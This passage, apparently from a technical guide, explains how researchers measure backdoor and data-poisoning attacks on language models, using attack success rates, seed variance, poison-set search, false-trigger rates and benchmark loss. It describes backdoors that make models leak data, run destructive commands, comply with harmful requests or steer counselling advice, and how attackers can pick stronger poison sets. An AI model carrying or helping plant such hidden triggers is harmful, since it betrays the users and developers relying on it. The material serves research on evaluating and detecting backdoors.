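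Hu and colleagues found no loss of general capability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks of common sense and school science, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. But these scores come from different models than the 92.7% does, because the researchers ran the benchmarks straight after pretraining, when the strongest attack had a Pass@32 of only 30.2%. The 58.5% is also an average over both triggers and both kinds of document, including combinations in which the attack barely worked, so it is weak evidence about successful backdoors. After the later training stages, the researchers tested capability only on shell commands.

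### Random seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it can determine the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

ASR can vary greatly between training runs of the same attack. In the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary string and declarations, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 prompts, which would give a confidence interval of about three percentage points either side of the average. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts for one trained model, and leaves out the variation between training runs, which was roughly ten times as large here.

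Hu and colleagues used a single seed when they tested smaller amounts of poison with the rare string, because of the cost. At the full 0.1%, that seed gave a Pass@32 of 20.0%, the highest of the three runs and nearly twice their average of 10.5%. Pass@32 was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with only 2,500. The researchers attribute this reversal to noise, which is much more plausible than less poison working better.

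Using a single seed can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small model to label prompts as malicious or harmless, with a backdoor that made it label malicious ones as harmless. With one run at each poison budget, the ASR was 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples and 100% at 25. Lelle then trained three models at every budget from 15 to 24 examples. The average ASR rose gradually from 31.1% to 93.9%, though it fell from 78.9% at 21 examples to 68.9% at 22, where the standard deviation between seeds was 21.7 points.

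Average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout. A stable ASR may therefore require far more runs than a stable capability score, especially near the budget at which an attack begins to work. The test used a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and only 60 malicious prompts, so the exact spread may not apply to larger chat models, but Hu and colleagues' runs show a similar pattern.

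### The choice of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, attack success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Researchers usually fix that number, draw the examples at random from a larger pool and report the result. Muhamed and colleagues tested whether it matters which examples are drawn. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

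The researchers used three backdoors in Llama 3 8B: one made it refuse harmless requests, one made it print a destructive command, and one made it agree to harmful requests. Each backdoor had a fixed target text, and an attack counted as successful if the output contained that text, ignoring capitalization. The model used greedy decoding, so each prompt got one attempt. The researchers also built SAILS, a search method that trains a small language model to predict a poison set's strength from its text, then runs the full test only on the most promising sets. The table gives the results of their smaller-scale tests.

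| Backdoor | Poisoned and clean examples | Random sets, average | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set chosen by SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 and 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Command | 5 and 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Compliance | 2 and 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |
| **Average** | | **24%** | **56%** | **77%** |

For the refusal backdoor, 82% of random sets of four poisoned examples had an ASR of exactly 0%, but four examples chosen differently made the model refuse 72% of the triggered requests. A researcher who drew only a few random sets would probably conclude, wrongly, that four poisoned examples are harmless. The 80% at the top of the overall range comes from a larger refusal test with nine poisoned examples, where random sets averaged 20%.

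The result for the "best" random set is less due to luck than the name suggests. Muhamed and colleagues picked the set by its loss on the target text for one group of prompts, then measured its ASR on another group. A set that just happened to suit the first group would have lost its advantage on the second.

The ASR may vary less in other experiments, though. The researchers deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that gave a noticeable ASR, so that the choice of examples could affect the result. With many more poisoned examples, most random sets might succeed and the gap would shrink. The results are most relevant to tests near that minimum, including those where researchers report a low ASR and conclude that the model is safe.

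The training procedure also affected the result. Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch training in most of their experiments, which computes each update from the whole training set. This makes the result reproducible, so any difference between two poison sets comes from the sets themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning uses mini-batches, which are small groups of examples in random order, so the result varies with the random seed.

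When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, full-batch training gave an ASR of 0% for all three backdoors, but mini-batch training on the same data gave up to 71% with individual seeds. A tester who used only full-batch training could wrongly conclude that extra clean data removes the backdoor. On the original amount of data, SAILS outperformed the strongest rival selection method under both training procedures, so the ranking of methods was more stable than the success rates.

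Muhamed and colleagues report no scores on general benchmarks. Their only measure of side effects in the main tests is the false-trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the attacker's behaviour, which stayed below 5%. They acknowledge that SAILS optimises only attack success. The experiments therefore don't show whether the strongest poison sets damage general ability more than the weak ones do. Training 50 times over on one or two hundred clean examples might also harm an unpoisoned model, and only a benchmark comparison with such a model, trained the same way, could separate that harm from any caused by the poison.

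### The choice of configuration

*PoisonForge* systematically varied the attack's settings other than the poisoned examples, in 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack trained models to insert a certain kind of word into poems. The poem-writing task activated this behavior, so there was no trigger phrase. For each model, the researchers mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. They tested 500 poem titles three times each and searched the outputs for the target with a word-boundary pattern.

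Each model was tested with 16 configurations. The target was a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer. It was either one fixed term or any member of the class, and it appeared either once or five times in each poisoned example. The mean attack success rate over all models and configurations was 38.8%. The highest was 91.5%, for Qwen 3 8B with any year as the target and five mentions. For 11 of the 12 models, the most successful configuration exceeded 70%.

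Both the mean and the maximum are accurate, but they can rank models differently:

| Model | Mean of 16 configurations | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 2 14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |

By the mean, Gemma 2 2B is more vulnerable than Qwen 3 4B. By the best configuration, it is less vulnerable by 12 points.

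The mean also depends on which configurations the researchers tested. Those with one mention averaged about 24% and those with five averaged about 54%. The overall mean of 38.8% weights the two kinds equally, so a study of only one kind would have reported a very different mean for the same models. The ASR also varied with the target. When the model could insert any member of the class and the examples contained five mentions, the ASR averaged 77.9% for years and 12.7% for singers.

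Longer outputs had lower success rates, even though a longer text has more places where the target could appear. With one fixed term that appeared once in each example, the ASR averaged 33.7% for outputs of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. The researchers' explanation is that a single word makes up a smaller part of a long training example, so the model gets a weaker signal to learn from. In a follow-up on one model, they changed only the target's position in the poisoned examples. At 1,000 words, with a year as the target, this raised the ASR from 13.2% to 45.6%, so length alone can't account for the low rate. The same model was also an exception to the general trend, because its ASR at 500 words was only 4.4%, lower than at 1,000 words.

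Other choices made just as much difference:

| What changed | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Writing task (a poem, a story from a short summary, a story from given facts) | 38.8%, 22.0%, 12.3% |
| Fine-tuning method (LoRA, full) | 43.1%, 4.7% |
| Text used for the training loss (answers only, instructions and answers) | 38.6%, 17.7% |
| Decoding (sampled, greedy) | 38.9%, 38.4% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison, while full fine-tuning spreads it out. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so each training step changed the trained weights more. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so it is too early to treat full fine-tuning as a defence.

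The decoding method hardly changed the average attack success rate when each method had one attempt per prompt. Sampling made some prompts succeed and others fail, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Pass@32, which had a large effect, allows 32 attempts per prompt.

The side effects in *PoisonForge* were small. The target appeared in 0.47% of outputs on unrelated tasks, which the researchers call spillover. Scores on three general benchmarks moved up or down by 1.0 point on average, and the largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement. With gains and losses offsetting each other, the average change was a gain of about 0.1 point, so the poisoned models showed no overall benign capability loss on these benchmarks.

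These benchmark scores come from one of the 16 configurations, with a single fixed year as the target and five mentions. The 91.5% comes from another, in which any year counted, so the two headline results again come from different models. The researchers also compared each poisoned model with the original model before any fine-tuning. In that comparison, a gain from the clean data could hide a loss from the poison. A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 clean examples alone would have been a better reference.

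### Mean or worst case?

The average attack success rate over random poison sets estimates how well an attacker would do with only one try and no rehearsal. For an attacker who can try many versions first, the best result found is a better estimate. In some cases, few individual results are close to the average.

Muhamed and colleagues, for example, tested a backdoor that made a shopping agent buy one expensive product whenever a user asked for sneakers. Across 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, the mean ASR was 8.5% and the median was 0%, but one in twenty pairs reached at least 66%, and the best reached 84%. An attacker with a single random try would probably fail. With 45 tries, the chance of finding at least one pair in the top 5% is $1-(1-0.05)^{45}$, or about 90%. This is the Pass@k formula again, applied to poison sets instead of outputs.

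Many attackers could afford to rehearse, since Muhamed and colleagues put the computing cost of one of their smaller searches at roughly 75 to 150 dollars. But an attacker may not know which model the victim will fine-tune. The researchers therefore tried ten sets chosen with SAILS for Llama 3 8B on nine other models, and compared the best of these with the best of ten random sets, using the loss on the target text. The best chosen set did better on six of the nine models for the refusal backdoor, six for compliance and four for the command. An attacker who rehearses on the wrong model thus keeps some of the advantage at best, so the worst case for a known model is too pessimistic when the attacker doesn't know the model.

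The highest success rate can also be partly luck. If researchers try 16 configurations with one seed each and report the best result, they tend to pick a configuration that had a favourable seed. When *PoisonForge* repeated some configurations with three sets of training data, the standard deviation was usually around 5 points, but for one configuration of Gemma 2 9B it was 16.2 points, with a mean of 63.7%. Training the highest-scoring configuration again with new seeds would give a fairer estimate of its success rate.

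Finally, the maximum ASR depends on how thoroughly the researchers search for effective poison sets. In the larger tests by Muhamed and colleagues, random poison sets had an average ASR of 28% across the three backdoors. The best of 10 sets averaged 34%, the best of 120 averaged 52%, and the sets chosen by SAILS averaged 69%. Researchers could report any of these figures as the success rate of the same attack with the same poison budget. A longer or better search might raise the average above 69%.

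## How do testers check that the behaviour stays where it was aimed?

A model with a high attack success rate (ASR) and normal benchmark scores can still produce the attacker's output for people who never used the trigger. Those people may report it, which could lead the developer to the backdoor. An output can also look like a successful attack when it would have appeared without any poisoning. Testers take a few extra measurements to check for both problems.

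| Measure | What the tester runs | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| False-trigger rate | The poisoned model on ordinary prompts without the trigger | The behaviour appears without the trigger |
| Spillover rate | The poisoned model on tasks or topics outside the target | The behaviour spreads beyond the poisoned task |
| Near-trigger accuracy | The poisoned model on prompts with a similar but wrong trigger | The model has learned only a rough version of the trigger |
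| Attack success rate difference | The poisoned and reference models on the targeted prompts | Part of the ASR has nothing to do with the poison |

### False triggers, spillover and near triggers

The false-trigger rate is the share of non-targeted prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour. It can be compared with the ASR only if the tester uses the same match rule for both. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoors that make agents pass on private data, using 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration. The ASR was above 94% in every configuration. The false-trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, depending on the model, 0.2% to 0.3% for two words, and 0.1% for five. Longer triggers probably misfire less because a harmless request seldom contains the whole combination of words by chance.

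When an attack targets a whole task or topic, the tester has no trigger phrase to leave out, and the same calculation is called the spillover rate. In *PoisonForge*, average spillover from the poem-writing attack was below 0.5%, but it reached 6.6% in one configuration. The rate depends on which other tasks the tester tries. An attack on poems would probably spill over less to arithmetic questions than to requests for song lyrics.

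Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested near triggers without using that term. They trained small language models to misclassify texts that mentioned James Bond, a trigger Wan and colleagues had used in 2023. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the full name had an attack success rate of 86.8%, compared with 42.7% for "James" alone and 40.8% for "Bond" alone. An unrelated name gave about 20%, which was the model's ordinary error rate, so either half of the trigger roughly doubled the errors.

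The researchers then trained the model on James Bond together with other names that the model represents in a similar way. The ASR for the full name rose only slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%, but for "James" alone it rose from 42.7% to 70.9%. A tester who measured only the ASR for the full name would have missed this second increase. Some attackers might welcome it, since the backdoor would still work when someone types only part of the trigger, but it also makes accidental discovery more likely.

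### The unpoisoned model on the same prompts

Gu and colleagues' street-sign test had already included the reference model on targeted inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, turned this control into a measure, the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\,\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{reference}}\,\right|$$

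To see what the subtraction does, let $p_i$ be 1 if the poisoned model produces the attacker's behaviour on prompt $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $c_i$ be the same for the reference model. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i = \frac{N_{\text{poisoned only}} - N_{\text{reference only}}}{N}$$

because the prompts on which both models succeed, or both fail, cancel out. The difference is therefore the share of prompts that succeed only with poisoning, minus the share that succeed only without it.

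Suppose a poisoned model succeeds on 60 of 100 targeted prompts and the reference model on 40. The ASR is 60%, but the ASRD is 20 points. If all 40 of the reference model's successes are among the poisoned model's 60, poisoning added 20 successes and removed none. If the two models share only 20 successes, poisoning added 40 and removed 20, and the ASRD is still 20 points. The overlap also changes the 95% margin of error, which is about 8 points either way in the first case and about 15 in the second. Testers should therefore keep the result for each prompt.

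The absolute value in the definition of the ASRD is unhelpful, because an attack that makes the behaviour rarer gets the same score as one that makes it more common by the same amount. A signed difference avoids this. The reference model's success rate also limits how much an attack can raise the ASRD. If the reference model already succeeds on 40% of the prompts, even a perfect attack can add only 60 percentage points.

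Shen and colleagues applied the measure to text classifiers. They studied attacks whose trigger is a property of the whole text, such as a poetic style or a certain sentence structure, because such triggers are harder to spot than an inserted word. The tester has to rewrite the text to activate them. The table shows some of their results for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tuned as a classifier.

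| Trigger | Task | Reference model | Poisoned model | ASRD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song-lyric style | Hate speech | 90.8% | 90.9% | 0.2 |
| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |

All five attacks have an ASR above 90%, but rewriting hate speech as song lyrics fooled the unpoisoned classifier almost as often as the poisoned one. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which by their measure happened with 21.1% of the test reviews in poetic style. It can also change the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. The small ASRD doesn't prove that the lyric backdoor failed, because the ASR on the unpoisoned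 classifier was already 90.8%. No attack could have added more than 9.2 points, so this test could hardly have detected a backdoor that worked.

When the target is a rare string, a reference chat model's rate is close to zero, because the model would have to choose each unlikely token in turn. The rate can be higher for a behaviour such as refusal, because a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways and developers train models to refuse some requests. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used one fixed refusal message as a target, and unpoisoned models gave it on at most 1.25% of triggered prompts. If any refusal had counted, the rate would have depended on the prompts. For example, a Llama model that Souly and colleagues had fine-tuned without poison refused 29% of harmless questions that sound harmful.

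Li and colleagues also tested backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. The averages over five attacks look almost the same for two of their models:

| Model | Unpoisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 89.8% | 10.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 57.6% |

The ASRD, which measures how much more often an attacker who uses the trigger succeeds because of the poisoning, was 74 points for Llama but less than 6 for Mistral, which already complied with most harmful requests. Comparing the poisoned Mistral models with and without the trigger gives a gap of 31 points, which measures how much the trigger matters once a model is poisoned. This gap is larger than Mistral's ASRD because the poisoned models complied less often than the original when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning itself apparently lowered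 compliance, and testers could check this by fine-tuning a reference model on the same data without the poison.

The baseline is harder to measure in a long conversation. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned counselling models so that a phrase expressing despair changed their advice. When the target was to name a specific antidepressant, the reference models never did so and the best attack had an ASR of 91.8%. Another version had a broader target, which was to steer the user towards some form of professional help or treatment over 15 replies. The poisoned Llama 3 model did this in 87.1% of replies and the reference model in 59.7%. With Qwen 2 the figures were 75.1% and 67.3%. A high baseline is to be expected here, since a good counsellor would often suggest professional help to someone in despair.

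Xia and colleagues gave the reference model the same conversation history as the poisoned model, including the poisoned model's earlier replies. For Llama 3, the gap between the two models was 56.2 points over the first three replies and 4.8 over the last five. Once the conversation had turned to treatment, the reference model tended to continue on that subject. It might have raised treatment less often in a conversation of its own, so the overall gap of 27.4 points probably understates the effect of the poison.

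### Gibberish, German and harmful requests

Souly and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor, and each needed a different control. For the gibberish backdoor, their largest experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, though some smaller models got half or double that amount. They trained each configuration with three seeds.

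They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent text.

Each model continued 300 text excerpts twice, once with the trigger at the end and once without. The researchers subtracted the average perplexity without the trigger from the average with it. With 250 poisoned documents, this difference exceeded 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes, far above the threshold of 50 for a successful attack. The documents' share of the training tokens was about 22 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest, so their number predicted success much better than their share did. Charts from Anthropic, the AI company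 that took part in the study, show perplexity without the trigger staying at about 50 or below throughout training.

Subtracting the untriggered result is a useful control, because a model that always wrote gibberish would show no rise in perplexity. But an average can hide the occasional case where the model writes gibberish without the trigger. If one of the 300 untriggered outputs had a perplexity of 500 and the others had 30, that one output would raise the average by less than 2.

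The next backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. They chose the language switch partly because an unpoisoned model would not normally change language without being asked. Compliance with harmful requests would have been a poor target at this stage, since a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway.

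They scored this backdoor by attack success rate (ASR), near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy, which here means 100% minus the false-trigger rate. The ASR again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR reached almost 100%, and the other two scores stayed high.

Near-trigger accuracy did fall somewhat in a separate test, where the model trained for a few steps on poisoned examples alone. Clean accuracy did not change, so tests with ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. When the researchers continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to nearly 100%, while the ASR declined slowly. Some clean training therefore made the backdoor weaker but more precise, and a tester who measured it only straight after the poisoning would have overestimated how easy it is to discover.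 Training aimed at the behaviour itself weakened the backdoor much more, and the ASR was close to zero after 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the original model refused, so the attack success rate (ASR) started at zero. For every poisoned example, the training data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

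One of the Llama models, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It refused every harmful request without a trigger but complied with 7% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger. Testers who measured only clean accuracy would have seen no sign that the backdoor could be activated without the exact trigger.

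### Rare leaks

A test that finds no leaks can still miss a substantial leak rate. If a model leaks on a share $p$ of ordinary prompts, the probability of seeing no leak in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

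If a backdoored model never shows the behaviour on 300 prompts without the trigger, the size of Souly and colleagues' gibberish test, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3% because it is two-sided, leaving 2.5% above the limit instead of 5%.

| Prompts without a leak | Leak rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
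| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests of command-line agents, poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. At a rate of 0.06%, a test of 300 prompts without the trigger would find no cases about five times in six.

Even a low false-trigger rate matters because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber triggered ones. Suppose people send a model a million prompts, of which ten contain the trigger. With an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% and a false-trigger rate of 0.1%, the model would show the attacker's behaviour on nine or ten of the triggered prompts and about 1,000 of the others. This backdoor would look excellent in a small test, but people would probably discover it before long.

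The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people send. If the leaks occur mostly on phrases close to the trigger, thousands of general questions may contain hardly any such phrases. Testing a few hundred of these phrases directly is then more likely to reveal the fault, but the resulting leak rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see it.

### Leaks and lost ability

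A leaking model can keep its benchmark scores. If a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly and prints the target string instead of an answer on a random 1% of them, its score falls by only 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error of nearly 3 points either way on 1,000 questions. If the string comes after a correct answer, the score may not fall at all. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the models with one-word triggers leaked on about 1% of ordinary prompts, while the backdoored models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%.

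A model can also lose general capability without showing the attacker's behaviour on clean prompts. Souly and colleagues' Llama model with 100% clean accuracy scored 20 points lower than the original on easy science questions, although fine-tuning without poison did even more damage. A false-trigger test can't detect this loss, because a wrong answer about science doesn't contain the attacker's behaviour.

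The two faults also reveal an attack in different ways. A developer can search for a strange command or an identical sentence in several unrelated conversations, and finding one points directly to the backdoor. A small fall in general ability has many innocent explanations, and a developer may notice it only by comparing the model with a suitable reference.

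## How is the loss of general capability measured, and what do benchmarks miss?

Testers usually measure general capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for marking the answers. A two-point drop in the score can be serious or meaningless, depending on the benchmark, the reference model and the number of questions, and some kinds of damage don't lower the score.

### The usual benchmarks

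| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | The right option out of four | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions that need more reasoning | The right option out of up to ten | a little over 10% |
| ARC (Easy and Challenge) | Answer school science questions | The right option, usually out of four | about 25% |
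| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | The right option out of four | 25% |
| GSM8K and MATH | Solve school word problems and competition problems | The right final answer | near 0% |
| HumanEval and MBPP | Write short Python programs | A program that passes a set of tests | near 0% |
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit | An output that meets the instructions | varies |

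Testers score multiple-choice questions in two ways. They can calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. Or they can have the model write an answer and use a program to extract the chosen letter. The second method also tests whether the model answers in the expected format.

The rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output can greatly change its score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studies compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. Tests of compressed models, like tests of poisoned ones, need to show whether the modified model is still as good as the original. When Singh changed only the extraction rule on GSM8K, one model's score went from 23.2% to 56.6% with the same outputs. So if poisoning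 changes how a model phrases its answers, a strict extraction rule can make it look worse at mathematics when it isn't.

Poisoning studies from 2026 still rely heavily on older multiple-choice tests. *PoisonForge* used MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used MMLU. In the second study, MMLU scores fell only slightly as the share of poisoned examples rose, except possibly in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

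These tests no longer separate the strongest models. GPT-4 scored about 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-Challenge in 2023, and leading models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024. A strong model could lose a good deal of ability and still answer easy questions correctly, so a harder test would be more likely to show the loss. Most poisoning experiments use much smaller open models, which still have some room to improve on the older tests.

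A test can also be too hard to show a loss. Souly and colleagues added a language-switching backdoor to the open model Pythia and ran standard benchmarks on it. On LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning, the unpoisoned model scored 23.0% and the poisoned one 22.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so the unpoisoned model had no measurable skill to lose.

### Choosing the reference model

When an attacker poisons fine-tuning data, comparing the poisoned model with the original mixes the effect of the poison with that of the clean examples. A second reference model, fine-tuned only on clean data, separates them:

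$$C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{poisoned}} = \underbrace{(C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{effect of fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{(C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{poisoned}})}_{\text{effect of the poison}}$$

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues compared the original Llama 3.1 8B model with two fine-tuned versions. One was trained on 1,000 examples without poison. The other was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and had a 96% attack success rate (ASR). Each model answered 100 questions per benchmark, and a program extracted the answers. PIQA tests practical common sense with two options per question. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and its score here is the share of questions the model refused to answer.

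| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model but 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the loss, and the poisoned data apparently prevented some of it.

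Souly and colleagues attribute part of the fall to answer format. Their fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, so the models had trouble replying with a single letter and sometimes explained the answer instead. They suggest that the poisoned model kept more ability because its training data was more varied, and that better harmless data would have prevented the loss. If so, the table is weak evidence of what either model knows. Scoring the questions by the probability the model assigned to each option would have been a useful check.

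The clean reference model was also an imperfect match. The poisoned model's training data included 100 refusals of harmful requests, one for each poisoned example, but under the same recipe a model without poison would have trained on none. The ten extra points of refusals on XSTest could therefore come from these refusal examples rather than the backdoor. A closer reference would keep the 100 refusals and replace only the 100 poisoned examples.

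The Pythia experiment came closer to this ideal. The poisoned model trained normally for 142,000 steps, then for 5 steps on poisoned data and 995 on clean data, matching the original's total of 143,000. Its eight benchmark scores differed from the original's by −1.0 to +0.6 points. The researchers' own measurement of the original model's LogiQA score differed from the published score by 1.5 points, more than any difference between the two models.

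Fine-tuning on good data can also change safety behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two small models fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and uses models fine-tuned only on correct advice as the reference. The correct advice alone lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 points, and that of Qwen3.5-9B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, by 31 points. If Kaplan had used the original models as the reference, these drops would also have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

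The original model is still the right reference for some questions. If an attacker uploads a modified version of a well-known model, users will compare it with the version they know and may notice a loss whatever its cause. The clean fine-tuned model is a better reference for measuring the harm done by the poison itself. Testing the original, clean fine-tuned and poisoned models requires one extra training run.

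### Absolute and relative loss

The absolute loss is the difference in percentage points, and the relative loss divides it by the reference score. When guessing gives a score *g*, a tester can also divide by the part of the score above guessing:

$$\text{Relative loss above chance} = \frac{C_{\text{reference}} - C_{\text{poisoned}}}{C_{\text{reference}} - g}$$

The next table applies all three to Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model, with the original as the reference.

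| Benchmark | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Relative loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 20 points | 21% | 29% |
| ARC-Challenge | 30 points | 36% | 51% |
| PIQA | 7 points | 9% | 27% |

The original model scored 76% on PIQA, 26 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The poisoned model scored seven points lower, losing about a quarter of that margin. By this measure, the damage on PIQA was almost as large as on ARC-Easy, where the absolute loss was nearly three times as big.

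The correction assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that gives no letter scores zero on that question, so format problems can push its score below chance. Because these models had format problems, the last column is only a rough guide. Writing "a 5% drop" without saying whether it is absolute or relative is a more common source of confusion. A fall from 40% to 38% is a relative loss of 5% but an absolute loss of only two percentage points.

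### How much of the difference is noise?

Like an ASR, a benchmark score would be slightly different on another sample of questions. For a score $C$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{C(1-C)/n}$. When two models each have a score near $C$ on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,C(1-C)}{n}}$$

When two models each have an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6.5 points on 100 questions and 0.5 points on 14,000, roughly the size of MMLU, if the scores are independent. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, so two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points on 100 questions. On the full MMLU, the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a difference of two points.

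In Souly and colleagues' table, with 100 questions per benchmark, the 25-point gap between the two fine-tuned models on ARC-Easy is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gaps of 13 points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on PIQA and 10 on XSTest are each less than two standard errors. The poisoned model did better on all three capability tests, so it probably kept more ability, but exactly how much more is uncertain. The table also compares single training runs, and a different seed might have given different gaps.

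As with reworded prompts, related questions make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the repeated problems gave 1.62.

Sampling a model's answers adds more noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. Lowering the temperature also makes the answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

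### Comparing answers to the same questions

Testers nearly always give both models the same questions, and they can use this to get a much more precise comparison. Suppose a reference model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a poisoned model answers 680:

| | Poisoned model right | Poisoned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 650 | 50 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 30 | 270 |

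The loss is two points. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6. But the 920 questions on which the models agree cancel out, as in the attack success rate difference. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the reference model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the poisoned model gets right. The standard error of the paired difference is

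$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

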